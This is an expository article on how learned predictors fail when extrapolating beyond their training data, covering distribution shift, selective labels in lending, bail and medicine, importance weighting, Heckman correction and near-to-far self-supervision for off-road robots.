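# Extrapolating a learned predictor beyond its training distribution: when and how it fails

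## What it means to predict where there are no reliable labels

A predictor is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a guess at something nobody has yet measured about it. To produce a learned predictor, an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs agree with known answers for a set of examples. Extrapolation means using the predictor on cases outside the range of those examples. A bank may want to know whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, or an engineer how high a river will rise in a storm stronger than any on record. The predictor returns a number in such cases just as it does in familiar ones. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) found that models in several social applications extrapolate often and without notice, and gave the example of a model that recommends clinical procedures for a patient older or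 younger than everyone in its training set.

An off-road robot gives a measurable example of the problem. From 2005 to 2008, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme in which ten teams wrote software for the same small vehicle, which had to cross unknown ground to a goal up to 200 metres away. The vehicle judged distance only by stereo vision, which calculates it from the images of two cameras mounted slightly apart. Hadsell (2008), in *Learning Long-Range Vision for an Offroad Robot*, put the useful range of stereo vision at 10 to 12 metres, or 12 to 15 at a higher image resolution. The images themselves extend to the horizon, and a person looking at them can easily pick out a distant path through the trees.

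Each small window of the camera image is an input, and its label is the correct answer for that window. In the system built by Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues (2007), the label was one of five categories ranging from clear ground to solid obstacle. The labelled region is the ground within stereo range, where the robot has both inputs and reliable labels. The target region is everything from there to the horizon, where it has inputs but still needs labels. The training distribution describes which pairs of input and label appear in the examples, and how often. Distance also changes the inputs, because an object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so a bush at 40 metres produces an input that no bush at 8 metres would. Even so, Hadsell and colleagues reported that their system, trained on labels from the stereo cameras, detected obstacles and paths at 30 to 40 metres.

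### Support, and three ways of lacking labels

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, including those absent from a particular dataset. For example, a river can rise above the highest level in a fifty-year record, and that higher level was already in the support. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, study such cases, which have low probability but are bound to occur in the long run. They describe interpolation as prediction where the training data are dense enough. Extrapolation is then prediction outside the labelled region or in nearly empty parts of it.

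Reliable labels can be lacking in three ways. First, labelled cases may be rare in the target region. The estimate there will be noisy, but it is based on some data, and collecting more cases or giving extra weight to the few that exist can improve it. Second, the target region may have no labelled cases, and collecting more from the same source won't supply any. Third, the relation between input and label may change. For example, a green patch might mean mown grass near a robot's starting point but chest-high scrub beyond a fence, so more labels from the near side would only reinforce the wrong prediction for the far side.

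A finite sample can miss inputs that its source can produce, so rare inputs are easy to confuse with inputs the source never produces. The difference still determines which methods apply. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) notes that existing methods do well when the training support covers the whole target support. It describes cases where the target support extends further as more common nowadays and less explored.

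### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A second vocabulary describes what differs between the two regions. Write p(x, y) for the joint probability of an input x and a label y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

The relation between input and label is a distribution, p(y | x), because identical inputs can have different labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses this form to allow for hidden causes and labelling errors, and treats a rule y = f(x) as the special case with neither.

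Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

Label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) associates it with problems in which the label causes the inputs, as an infection causes symptoms. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and that 90% of the infected and 10% of the others have a fever. Among 1,000 patients, 90 infected and 90 uninfected people have a fever, so half of those with a fever are infected. If prevention then cuts the infection rate to 1%, 9 infected and 99 uninfected people have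 a fever, so only one in twelve of those with a fever is infected. The fever rates among infected and uninfected people haven't changed, but a predictor trained on the old patients overstates the risk sixfold for patients with a fever.

Concept shift means that p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it occurs in domains where people define a class relative to some frame of reference. Whether a salary counts as high would be an example. The same paper calls label shift "prior probability shift", and terminology is inconsistent enough that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) titled a paper *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

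Covariate shift is often the mildest of these where the supports overlap, but it requires a large assumption where there are no labelled cases. The labelled data contain no examples from p(y | x) for inputs that never occurred, and *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) points out that whether p(y | x) is even well defined outside the support depends on what one assumes about the distribution. Calling the robot's problem covariate shift assumes that far terrain follows the same rule as near terrain, which nobody can verify using only data from within 12 metres.

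### Two functions that fit the same data

The difficulty appears even when the input is a single number. Suppose every labelled case has x between 0 and 1, and y equals x in each. One function that fits the data exactly is y = x everywhere. Another is y = x up to 1 and y = 2 − x beyond it. At x = 2, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

A million more cases from the same interval would not distinguish the two candidates, and neither would testing on held-out cases, since those also lie between 0 and 1. Infinitely many other functions also fit. For any number c, the function that equals x up to 1 and x + (c − 2)(x − 1) afterwards fits perfectly, has no jump, and predicts c at x = 2. Engelke and colleagues state that without data in a region there is no information about it, and that any statistical guarantee needs additional assumptions.

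Unlabelled inputs from the target region do not solve this problem. The robot has many of them, since every frame shows distant ground. But Tasche (2023), writing about the estimation of class proportions, observes that nobody can distinguish between two joint distributions that both match the observed inputs. For example, knowing that many new cases have x near 2 does not determine whether y is 2 or 0 there. Narrowing the candidates requires something more, and Tasche names causal reasoning as a popular choice, which usually leads people to assume either covariate shift or label shift.

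A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions by which it picks one function among all those that fit the data. Every learner has one, whether or not anybody chose it. A straight-line fit predicts 2 at x = 2, while a method that carries the last observed value outward predicts 1. A preference for simple functions favours y = x, but that function is wrong if x is the number of hours since someone left home for a two-hour walk and y is their distance from the front door, because the walker turns back at x = 1. Outside the labelled region, a prediction is only as reliable as the learner's assumptions about the world.

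If someone knows that a function is a straight line and the labels are exact, two labelled points fix its value at x = 2,000,000 as surely as at x = 2. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a model can extend its predictions correctly beyond the training data only if its internal computation has the same structure as the process that produced those data. In their example, a wave pattern, a model that had recovered the exact rule could identify 56.3% of distant queries as already settled by the training data. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to those queries, and distance-based uncertainty measures rated the same queries as the most doubtful. The criterion is persuasive as a condition for exact answers but too strong as a condition for useful ones, because a robot can tell scrub from grass at 40 metres without the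 equations of either.

### The convex hull argument

It is easy to see where the training data end when there is one input variable, but not when there are thousands. Traditionally, a prediction counts as interpolation if its input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. On a line, it is the stretch from the smallest value to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

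*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) claims that, taken literally, this definition makes almost all of modern machine learning extrapolation, and puts the threshold at about 100 dimensions. A new point lies inside the hull only if, in every direction, some training point reaches at least as far out. More dimensions mean more directions, and the new point falls outside if it reaches farther than every training point in just one of them. The paper cites a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to one if the number of training points is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if it is below. At d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

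New images can fall outside the convex hull of the training images even after a trained network has compressed them. Balestriero and colleagues used a standard image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and tested it on ImageNet, which has about a million training images. When they kept 10 of the 512 numbers, chosen at random, 90% of test images lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10, another common benchmark, lay outside the hull, both in raw pixels and in the 64 numbers from which a trained network makes its final decision.

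Image classifiers nevertheless get most such test images right. If nearly every new image lies outside the hull, then being outside doesn't distinguish the images a model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalize, and the evidence supports them. It doesn't show that we can ignore extrapolation because networks do it all the time. Their test images came from the same source as the training images, so they were inside the support even when they were outside the hull of one finite sample. Success on them is no evidence about the robot's distant bush. Yousefzadeh similarly distinguishes moderate steps outside the hull, which stay within the scope of the training set, from leaving that scope altogether, as when a shoe classifier is given a liver scan.

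The hull is also an unreliable guide for points inside it. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies training data that lie only along the coordinate axes, with at most one variable away from zero, and test cases that combine the variables freely. Suppose a laboratory has tested two drugs separately, at doses from 0 to 1, but never together. A patient who takes 0.4 of each is well inside the hull, but the two-function problem still arises. The functions y = 0 and y = x₁x₂ agree on every case the laboratory has tested, but they predict 0 and 0.16 for this patient.

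### What the representation treats as familiar

It is more useful to ask whether the features that determine a case's label appeared in the training data than whether the case lies outside the hull. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by supposing that two hidden variables, c and s, generate each input, and that only c determines the label. For a photograph, c might be the kind of animal and s the background or the camera angle. A new input can lie far outside the training support because of its value of s, even though its value of c appears in the training data. If a method can recover c, the same rule from c to the label still applies.

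Whether it can be recovered depends on how s acts. When s changes only some of the pixels, as a background does, the theorem allows a shift of any size, so a cow can still be recognized on the moon. When s changes every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, the classes must be well separated and the shift moderate, and viewing a cat from behind may be too large a shift. In both cases, the guarantee assumes that s does not affect the label in the target region, which labelled data from elsewhere cannot confirm.

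In the largest test of the idea among these works, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 tasks. In each, they removed a whole group of materials from training, such as everything containing magnesium, and then predicted properties of that group. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. On one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and a much simpler tree-based model did so for 68%. These models describe an element by attributes such as its place in the periodic table, so an unseen element can have attributes close to those of elements seen in training. A language model that received the element's symbol only as a token did worst on most of these tasks, possibly because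 it lacked such attributes.

Li and colleagues then mapped where the held-out materials fell in the models' internal representations. When they left out magnesium, the training data covered 76% of the test materials well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the test materials fell outside the covered area. R² was close to 0 for those materials and above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds that were covered. More data did not improve predictions for uncovered materials. With hydrogen left out, raising the training set from ten thousand to a million structures increased the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold.

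These results are a good reason to examine the representation before calling a test hard or easy, but the representation is less dependable for warning that a single prediction may fail. Coverage tracked error only on average in Li and colleagues' data, and they measured it on a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space. Balestriero and colleagues had earlier applied eight other projection methods to points that all lie outside one another's hull, and the resulting plots made the points look like cases of interpolation. A more basic problem is that a network learns its representation from the labelled region and may discard the feature that makes a new case different. Yousefzadeh notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. Conversely, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025)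 reports that data can belong to a model's task without belonging to its training distribution, and that a search of the model's internal space has so far found no statistic that explains this.

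## Finding out why labels are missing, and reweighting the ones that exist

Comparing inputs can show where labels are missing but not why. The reason determines whether the existing labels are any guide to the missing ones, so the first step is to find out why some cases were labeled and others weren't. Often the reason is somebody's decision. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied data of this sort, where labels are called selective because they exist only for cases that an earlier human decision let through.

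Let R = 1 for a case with a label and R = 0 for a case without one. Labels are missing purely at random if P(R = 1 | x, y) is the same for every case. This happens if a hospital picks 1,000 scans by lottery and examines only those, and the only loss is a smaller sample. Labels are missing for recorded reasons if P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x). This happens if the hospital examines every scan from patients over 60 and a tenth of the others, and the patient's age is among the inputs. The labelled patients are older than the rest, but among patients of the same age, those with and without labels have the disease equally often, so the shift between the two groups is a covariate shift. Labels are missing for hidden reasons if the chance of a label still depends on y among cases with the same x, for instance because doctors chose scans from patients who looked unwell and nobody recorded that.

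Statisticians use the easily misread term "missing at random" for labels when the reasons they are missing are recorded. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use it for cases where, given a person's attributes, the presence of a label carries no further information about the outcome. The available data alone can't establish this, because checking it would require the missing labels. Whoever made the decisions has to supply evidence of what they could see, which parts of it they recorded and how often they overrode their own rules.

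### Loans that the lender refused

Suppose 2,000 loan applicants look alike on file. Half have a steady income, and 5% of those would default, compared with 35% of the other half. A loan officer asks about income in an interview, approves only the applicants with a steady income and doesn't record the answer. The lender's data contain 1,000 loans and 50 defaults. A model trained on them learns a default rate of 5% and applies it to everyone with such a file. Held-out loans would also show a default rate of about 5%, because they too went to people with steady incomes. If the lender relied on the model and approved all 2,000 applicants, it would expect 100 defaults and get 400.

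Adding income to the file would record the previously hidden reason, but the lender would still have no labels for applicants without a steady income. It would also need to lend to some of them. If the officer had approved 100 of them at random, about 35 would have defaulted, and a model with the income field could learn the higher rate. A model without that field would learn an overall default rate of 7.7% (85 defaults in 1,100 loans), still far below the true average of 20%.

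Refused applicants can greatly outnumber approved ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications without one. About 16% of the loans ended in default, but nobody can tell from these records how many of the rejected applications, which make up 86% of the total, would have done so. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness for the whole applicant pool.

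Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing labels by reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid from the behaviour of accepted ones. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this in 2004 and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. A model's output can also easily be mistaken for evidence about the people refused. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a credit-scoring model for small businesses in Malaysia on approved applicants and used it to score 264 rejected ones. The model classified 256 of them as high risk, and the paper concluded that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. But the comparison included no repayment outcomes, so it shows only that the model and the lender mostly agree, and both could be wrong.

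Sometimes the missing labels can still be collected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* concerns software that trades crypto tokens. A token's price keeps moving after the software declines to buy it, so the developers can track the price and see how the rejected trade would have turned out. Lenders can't do this with a refused loan, because there is no repayment to observe.

### Importance weighting

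If the reasons for missing labels are all in the inputs, the labelled cases can stand in for the target cases after a correction for how often each type of input occurs. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss on a case, for example 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under covariate shift, the expected loss at a given x, which we can write L(x), is the same in both regions. The average loss on the target cases is therefore

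Σ p_target(x) L(x) = Σ p_labelled(x) × [p_target(x) / p_labelled(x)] × L(x).

The right-hand side is an importance-weighted average over labelled cases, where each case has weight w(x) = p_target(x) / p_labelled(x). The derivation also requires overlap, meaning that p_labelled(x) is above zero wherever p_target(x) is, since otherwise the denominator would be zero.

Suppose 90% of labelled cases are type A and 10% are type B, while target cases are half and half. A model makes errors on 5% of type A cases and 30% of type B cases. Its error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% on the labelled cases and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% on the target cases. To correct for the difference, each labelled case is weighted by its type's share of target cases divided by its share of labelled cases, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for type A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for type B. The weighted error rate on the labelled cases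 is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% ≈ 17.5%, which matches the error rate on the target cases.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine much of it. The usual measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. With 1,000 labelled cases, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is about 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360. If type B made up only 1% of the labelled cases, each of the ten type B cases would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

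An effective sample size calculated from data can be misleading when the weights are very uneven. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) simulated two million cases whose chance of having a label depended on the outcome. The true effective size was about 96,000, but three runs of the same simulation gave estimates of 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000. The estimate will be too high if the sample happens to contain none of the rare cases with enormous weights.

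Developers can also use the weights in training by multiplying each example's loss by w(x). This helps most when the model is too simple to fit both types, so that reducing errors on one increases errors on the other. It helps less when the model can fit p(y | x) for every type, because with enough data the weighted and unweighted versions converge on the same function. The same weights can also correct prediction intervals (covered in the later section on estimating error).

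### Estimating the weights with a classifier

For two types of case, counting is enough to find the weights. For images or long application forms, it is hopeless to estimate p_target(x) and p_labelled(x) separately, but their ratio is much easier to obtain. Pool the labelled and target inputs, ignore the original labels, and train a classifier to predict which group each input came from. If c(x) is the probability it gives to "target", Bayes' rule implies

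c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [n_target × p_target(x)] / [n_labelled × p_labelled(x)],

where n_target and n_labelled are the numbers of cases in each group. Multiplying both sides by n_labelled / n_target gives w(x).

With 1,000 cases from each group in the earlier example, the pool contains 1,400 cases of type A, of which 500 are target cases, so c = 0.357 and w = 0.357/0.643 = 0.56. It contains 600 cases of type B, of which 500 are target cases, so c = 0.833 and w = 5. The method requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, especially near 1. If c should be 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.995, the weight doubles from 99 to 199, even though the error hardly affects the classifier's accuracy.

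The same classifier can also test for shift. If it can't beat guessing on held-out cases, it has found no difference between the labelled and target inputs. In the example, the best possible classifier assigns type A to the labelled group and type B to the target group, and is right 70% of the time instead of 50%. Near-perfect accuracy suggests that the two sets of inputs barely overlap. A classifier could probably use texture and apparent size to separate a robot's near and far image windows almost perfectly, which would make the weights for the far windows useless.

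This test has two limits. First, it can pick up differences that have nothing to do with the label. *Hidden Tails* notes that in the LendingClub files, rejected applications list an exact credit score, while issued loans list the midpoint of a score range. A classifier could separate the groups by that formatting alone. The second limit is more serious: the test doesn't use y. In the loan example, approved and refused applicants have identical files, so the classifier can only guess and the test finds no shift, although one group defaults seven times as often as the other.

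### Types of case with no labels at all

Suppose the target cases are 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, and nobody has ever labelled a type C case. The weight for type C is 0.2 divided by zero. Software may not report the problem, because it calculates weights only for labelled cases, and none of those are type C. One sign of the problem is that the correct weights average 0.8 over the labelled cases instead of 1. Many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this sign and in effect assumes that type C behaves like a mixture of types A and B. With the same error rates as before, types A and B contribute 14 percentage points to the target error, and type C could add anything from 0 to 20 more.

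Decision rules often produce this situation by design. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold and sees outcomes only for those people. The probability of seeing a label is one at or above the threshold and zero below it. The next model is trained on these outcomes, so if the current model wrongly scores a group below the threshold, the new training data contains no outcomes from that group that could reveal the mistake. A robot that collects labels only from ground it has driven over has a related problem, because nearly all of its labels are positive.

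De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often can't handle selective labels, even when there are no unobserved variables. If experts always refuse a certain kind of case, for example, there are no labelled cases of that kind to reweight. They propose that a refusal on which experts would agree can take the place of the missing label. These substitute labels are only as accurate as the experts' shared judgement, and a prejudice they all hold would enter the data as fact.

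A lender can restore overlap by approving a random one in twenty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Each of those loans then represents twenty applicants. In the loan example, about 35% of these extra loans would default, and those losses are the cost of the labels. A court can't reasonably release a random sample of defendants it believes are dangerous, nor can a hospital randomly withhold treatment it believes is necessary.

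### Hidden reasons for selection

Weighting by the inputs gives all labelled cases with the same x the same weight, so it can't correct for differences among them that x does not record. In the loan example, the files of approved applicants have the same distribution as the files of all applicants, so every weight equals 1 and the weighted default rate is still 5%.

When the reason some cases are labeled and others aren't is hidden, it can also reverse a model's ranking of cases. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and 100 of them have a heart condition that it doesn't show. Doctors test 90 of these 100 because of their symptoms, and 45 of the other 900. Of the 135 tested patients, 90 have the condition, or 67%. Among another 1,000 patients with an alarming ECG, 400 have a heart condition. Doctors test 900 of them regardless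 of symptoms and find it in 40%. A model trained on the tested patients therefore predicts a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an alarming one. Among untested patients, the true rates are about 1% for a normal ECG and 40% for an alarming one. Reweighting by ECG result doesn't correct the error, because giving each tested patient with a normal ECG a weight of 1,000/135 increases the sick and the healthy in equal proportion and leaves the rate at 67%.

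Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, derived this mechanism and simulated it. They measured ranking by AUC, the probability that a model places a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). In the simulation, 70 per cent of the sick patients had a condition that the model's input couldn't reveal. As testing came to depend more on symptoms, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5, and it reached 0.38 when testing followed the symptom-based policy completely. Weights based on the true chance of being tested, which took the symptoms into account, prevented this reversal, but weights based on the model's input didn't.

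They then trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The label was whether doctors inserted a stent or performed bypass surgery within ten days. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients. Among patients who had neither this examination nor a stress test, their AUCs for predicting serious heart events in the next 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. The two groups were scored on different outcomes because untested patients had no stent-or-bypass label, and some of the 30-day events had causes other than a missed diagnosis.

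A further experiment makes the change of outcome a less likely explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on individual diagnoses from a Chinese hospital, then applied them all to the same untested American patients, using the same 30-day outcome. A model for blocked arteries, which often leave a visible trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with its lowest risk scores, 34.3% had a serious heart event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with its highest. They advise training on conditions that the inputs can reveal and testing the model on patients outside the testing pathway. A developer can follow the first part without knowing why doctors ordered each test, but has to give up on predicting conditions that the ECG can't show.

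### Comparing decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, the more lenient ones produce labels for cases that the stricter ones would have left unlabelled. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in an evaluation method they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 70 of 100, and 10 of those 70 fail to return for trial. To compare a model with the stricter judge, contraction starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and treats the 20 with the highest predicted risk as detained. This leaves 70 defendants, all with known outcomes. If 6 of them failed to return, the model did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

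The comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained defendant would have done, and it works even if the judges saw things that the model didn't. It does require that cases be randomly assigned to judges, because otherwise the lenient judge might have received easier cases. It also can't assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, or one that would release anyone whom that judge detained.

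Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the idea to bail decisions. They found that stricter judges drew the additional defendants they jailed from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the next riskiest. If these judges had chosen the additional defendants by predicted risk, they could have jailed 48.2% as many people for the same reduction in crime, or achieved a 75.8% larger reduction at the same detention rate. For a rule that re-ranked all defendants, including those in jail, some outcomes would be unknown, so Kleinberg and colleagues calculated a range of results, including a worst case that in effect assumes every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

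*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the approach from testing models to training them. It treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a label exists but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. Comparing decision-makers does not help with the kind of defendant whom every judge detains.

### The Heckman correction

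The economist James Heckman proposed a correction for hidden reasons in 1979, and it relies on an explicit model of selection. Suppose the outcome is a number, such as the profit on a loan, given by y = βx + e, where e collects everything about the applicant that x leaves out. The lender approves the application if γz + u is above zero, where z contains the recorded influences on approval and u the unrecorded ones. If u and e have a correlation ρ, approved applicants are unusual in their hidden traits as well as their recorded ones. Assuming that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and e having a standard deviation σ, the average outcome among approved applicants is

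βx + ρσ λ(γz), where λ(t) = φ(t) / Φ(t).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at t and Φ is the area under it to the left of t. For an applicant whose recorded traits gave a 90% chance of approval, λ is about 0.2. For one approved despite a 10% chance, it is about 1.75, because something favourable but unrecorded must have outweighed the poor recorded traits. The analyst first estimates each applicant's chance of approval from all applications, then calculates λ and adds it as a variable to a regression on the approved loans. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and removing the λ term from the fitted equation leaves βx as the prediction for any applicant before selection.

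The method relies heavily on the assumed normal distribution, which the data can't confirm for applicants who never received a loan. In practice it also needs an instrument, a variable in z that affects approval but not repayment, such as how busy the branch was that day. Without one, λ is so close to a straight line over much of its range that the regression can hardly distinguish it from x. If the supposed instrument does affect repayment, the correction can make the estimate worse.

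A shadow variable reverses these roles. It must predict the outcome but, given the outcome and the other inputs, have no influence on who gets a label. Bücker re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable because the lender was predicting the same outcome from the same characteristics, and would have used any that helped in its decision. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. Those decisions also depend on the prognosis the model is supposed to supply, and perhaps on unrecorded bedside factors, so the usual corrections are hard to justify.

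### Bounds

Even without a defensible account of selection, we can calculate how much the missing labels could change the result. In the loan example, anywhere from none to all of the refused half might have defaulted, so the default rate for all applicants lies between 2.5% and 52.5%. The same arithmetic gives a range of 2% to 89% for LendingClub's 2012 applications. Each additional assumption narrows the range. Liu and colleagues show that, for their measures of accuracy and fairness, the range shrinks to a single value, which weighting recovers, if the recorded attributes explain selection and every kind of person has a chance of a label that stays above some fixed minimum.

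Even wide bounds can be enough to show that one decision rule is better than another. Liu and colleagues show how to check, for some measures of accuracy and fairness, whether any possible values of the missing labels would make the current rule an efficient compromise between the two. If none would, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups they consider and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. They have proved this mathematically but not yet applied it to real decisions.

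## Using a trusted short-range sensor to label what a camera sees far away

A robot's stereo vision works nearby and becomes unreliable farther away, so whether a patch of ground has a label depends mainly on its distance, which the robot can estimate and record. This is simpler than the case of a lender that lacks labels for refused applicants, because nobody chose which patches to label. But reweighting can't help with a patch 40 metres away, because stereo never labels any patches at that distance.

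Near-to-far learning relies on an assumption about appearance instead of on overlap. Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues describe it in *Online Learning for Offroad Robots* as using a reliable module with limited scope to label training data for another module with wider scope. The earlier examples they give include a laser scanner that labels satellite images and wheel sensors that label laser readings. Roboticists call this self-supervision, which Nava, Guzzi and colleagues (2018) define in *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* as a robot acquiring ground-truth labels autonomously.

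### The problem and the assumption behind it

Hadsell states the problem in terms of two distances. At time t, the robot has a training set

S = {(Xᵢ, yᵢ) : distance of i from the camera < d},

where Xᵢ is a window of the camera image and yᵢ is its label from stereo vision. The task is to label every window in the larger set

T = {Xᵢ : distance of i from the camera < D}.

For her robot, d was about 12 metres and D could extend to the horizon.

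Let g(x) be the description of a window that the classifier works with, such as its average colour or a list of learned features. Labels transfer from near to far ground if

p(y | g(x), near) = p(y | g(x), far).

In other words, the same appearance must mean the same thing at both distances. The values of g(x) for distant windows must also occur among those for near windows. This is the overlap condition applied to the description instead of the raw image.

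Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. If g(x) keeps every pixel, near and far windows look so different that they hardly overlap. If it keeps only the average colour, they overlap easily, but the same colour can belong to different things. Suppose a robot is driving along a brown track through brown rocks, and their colours don't change with distance. Within 12 metres, 95% of brown windows show track and 5% show rock. Farther ahead the track bends away, and only 60% of brown windows show track. A classifier that uses only colour labels all brown windows passable, so its error rate on them is 5% nearby and 40% farther ahead.

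Roads and obstacles may also look different far away because of illumination and the frequency of their texture (Lookingbill, Rogers and Lieb, 2007). The individual stones of a gravel road, for example, are visible from 5 metres but blur together at 50.

The robot can check overlap without labels by running the classifier test from the previous section on the windows' descriptions, but it has to drive closer to check whether a description means the same thing at both distances. A lender can't make the equivalent check on applicants it refuses, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

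### Stanley's colour model

The method had an early success with Stanley, the driverless vehicle that won DARPA's 2005 Grand Challenge, a 132-mile desert race. Stanley's lasers measured the shape of the ground, but power limitations restricted their range to about 22 metres. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes using a camera to extend that range to about 70 metres.

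Stanley first used its lasers and estimated position to find a patch of drivable ground just ahead. It then located the same patch in the camera image and used the pixels inside it as examples of what the road looked like at that moment. *Adaptive Road Following using Self-Supervised Learning and Reverse Optical Flow* (Lieb, Lookingbill and Thrun, 2005) had described an earlier method that built its templates of the road's appearance by assuming that the vehicle was on the road. Stanley could use its lasers to check the patch instead.

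The next step was to summarize the colours in the patch. Each pixel is a point in a three-dimensional space of red, green and blue values, and the pixels of a road form one or more clouds in that space, perhaps one for pale dust and another for darker tyre tracks. Stanley's software described these clouds by a mixture of Gaussians, in which each cloud has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ that records how far it spreads in each direction. It then scored the other pixels in the image by their Mahalanobis distance from the clouds, given by

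D(c)² = (c − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − μ)

for a pixel of colour c. This measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose the road's red values vary by 10 around their mean and its blue values by 4, independently of each other. A pixel 20 units too red is 2 standard deviations from the road's colour, while one 20 units too blue is 5 away. Pixels close enough to some cloud counted as drivable, and the software entered the result in a map for the path planner.

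All the training examples were road, so the model learned what drivable ground looked like but nothing about obstacles. It treated unfamiliar colours as suspect and familiar colours as safe, and either judgement could be wrong. A deep shadow might make good road look unfamiliar, which would delay the vehicle. A brown object on a brown road was more serious, because the camera system couldn't detect it. The object's colours fall within the road's range of colours, so no threshold can separate the two, and more examples of brown road wouldn't help.

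Dahlkamp and colleagues evaluated the method by running a scoring program on real driving data. The program scored map cells 25 to 50 metres ahead of the vehicle, beyond the lasers' range, so the scores measured performance in the target region. Recorded driving suits this test because a vehicle travelling at 35 mph gets within laser range of ground 50 metres away in less than two seconds.

### Why the camera controlled only the speed

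Stanley's designers let the camera influence the vehicle's speed limit but never its steering. The limit was 35 mph when the camera's map showed clear road well beyond the lasers' range, and 25 mph otherwise.

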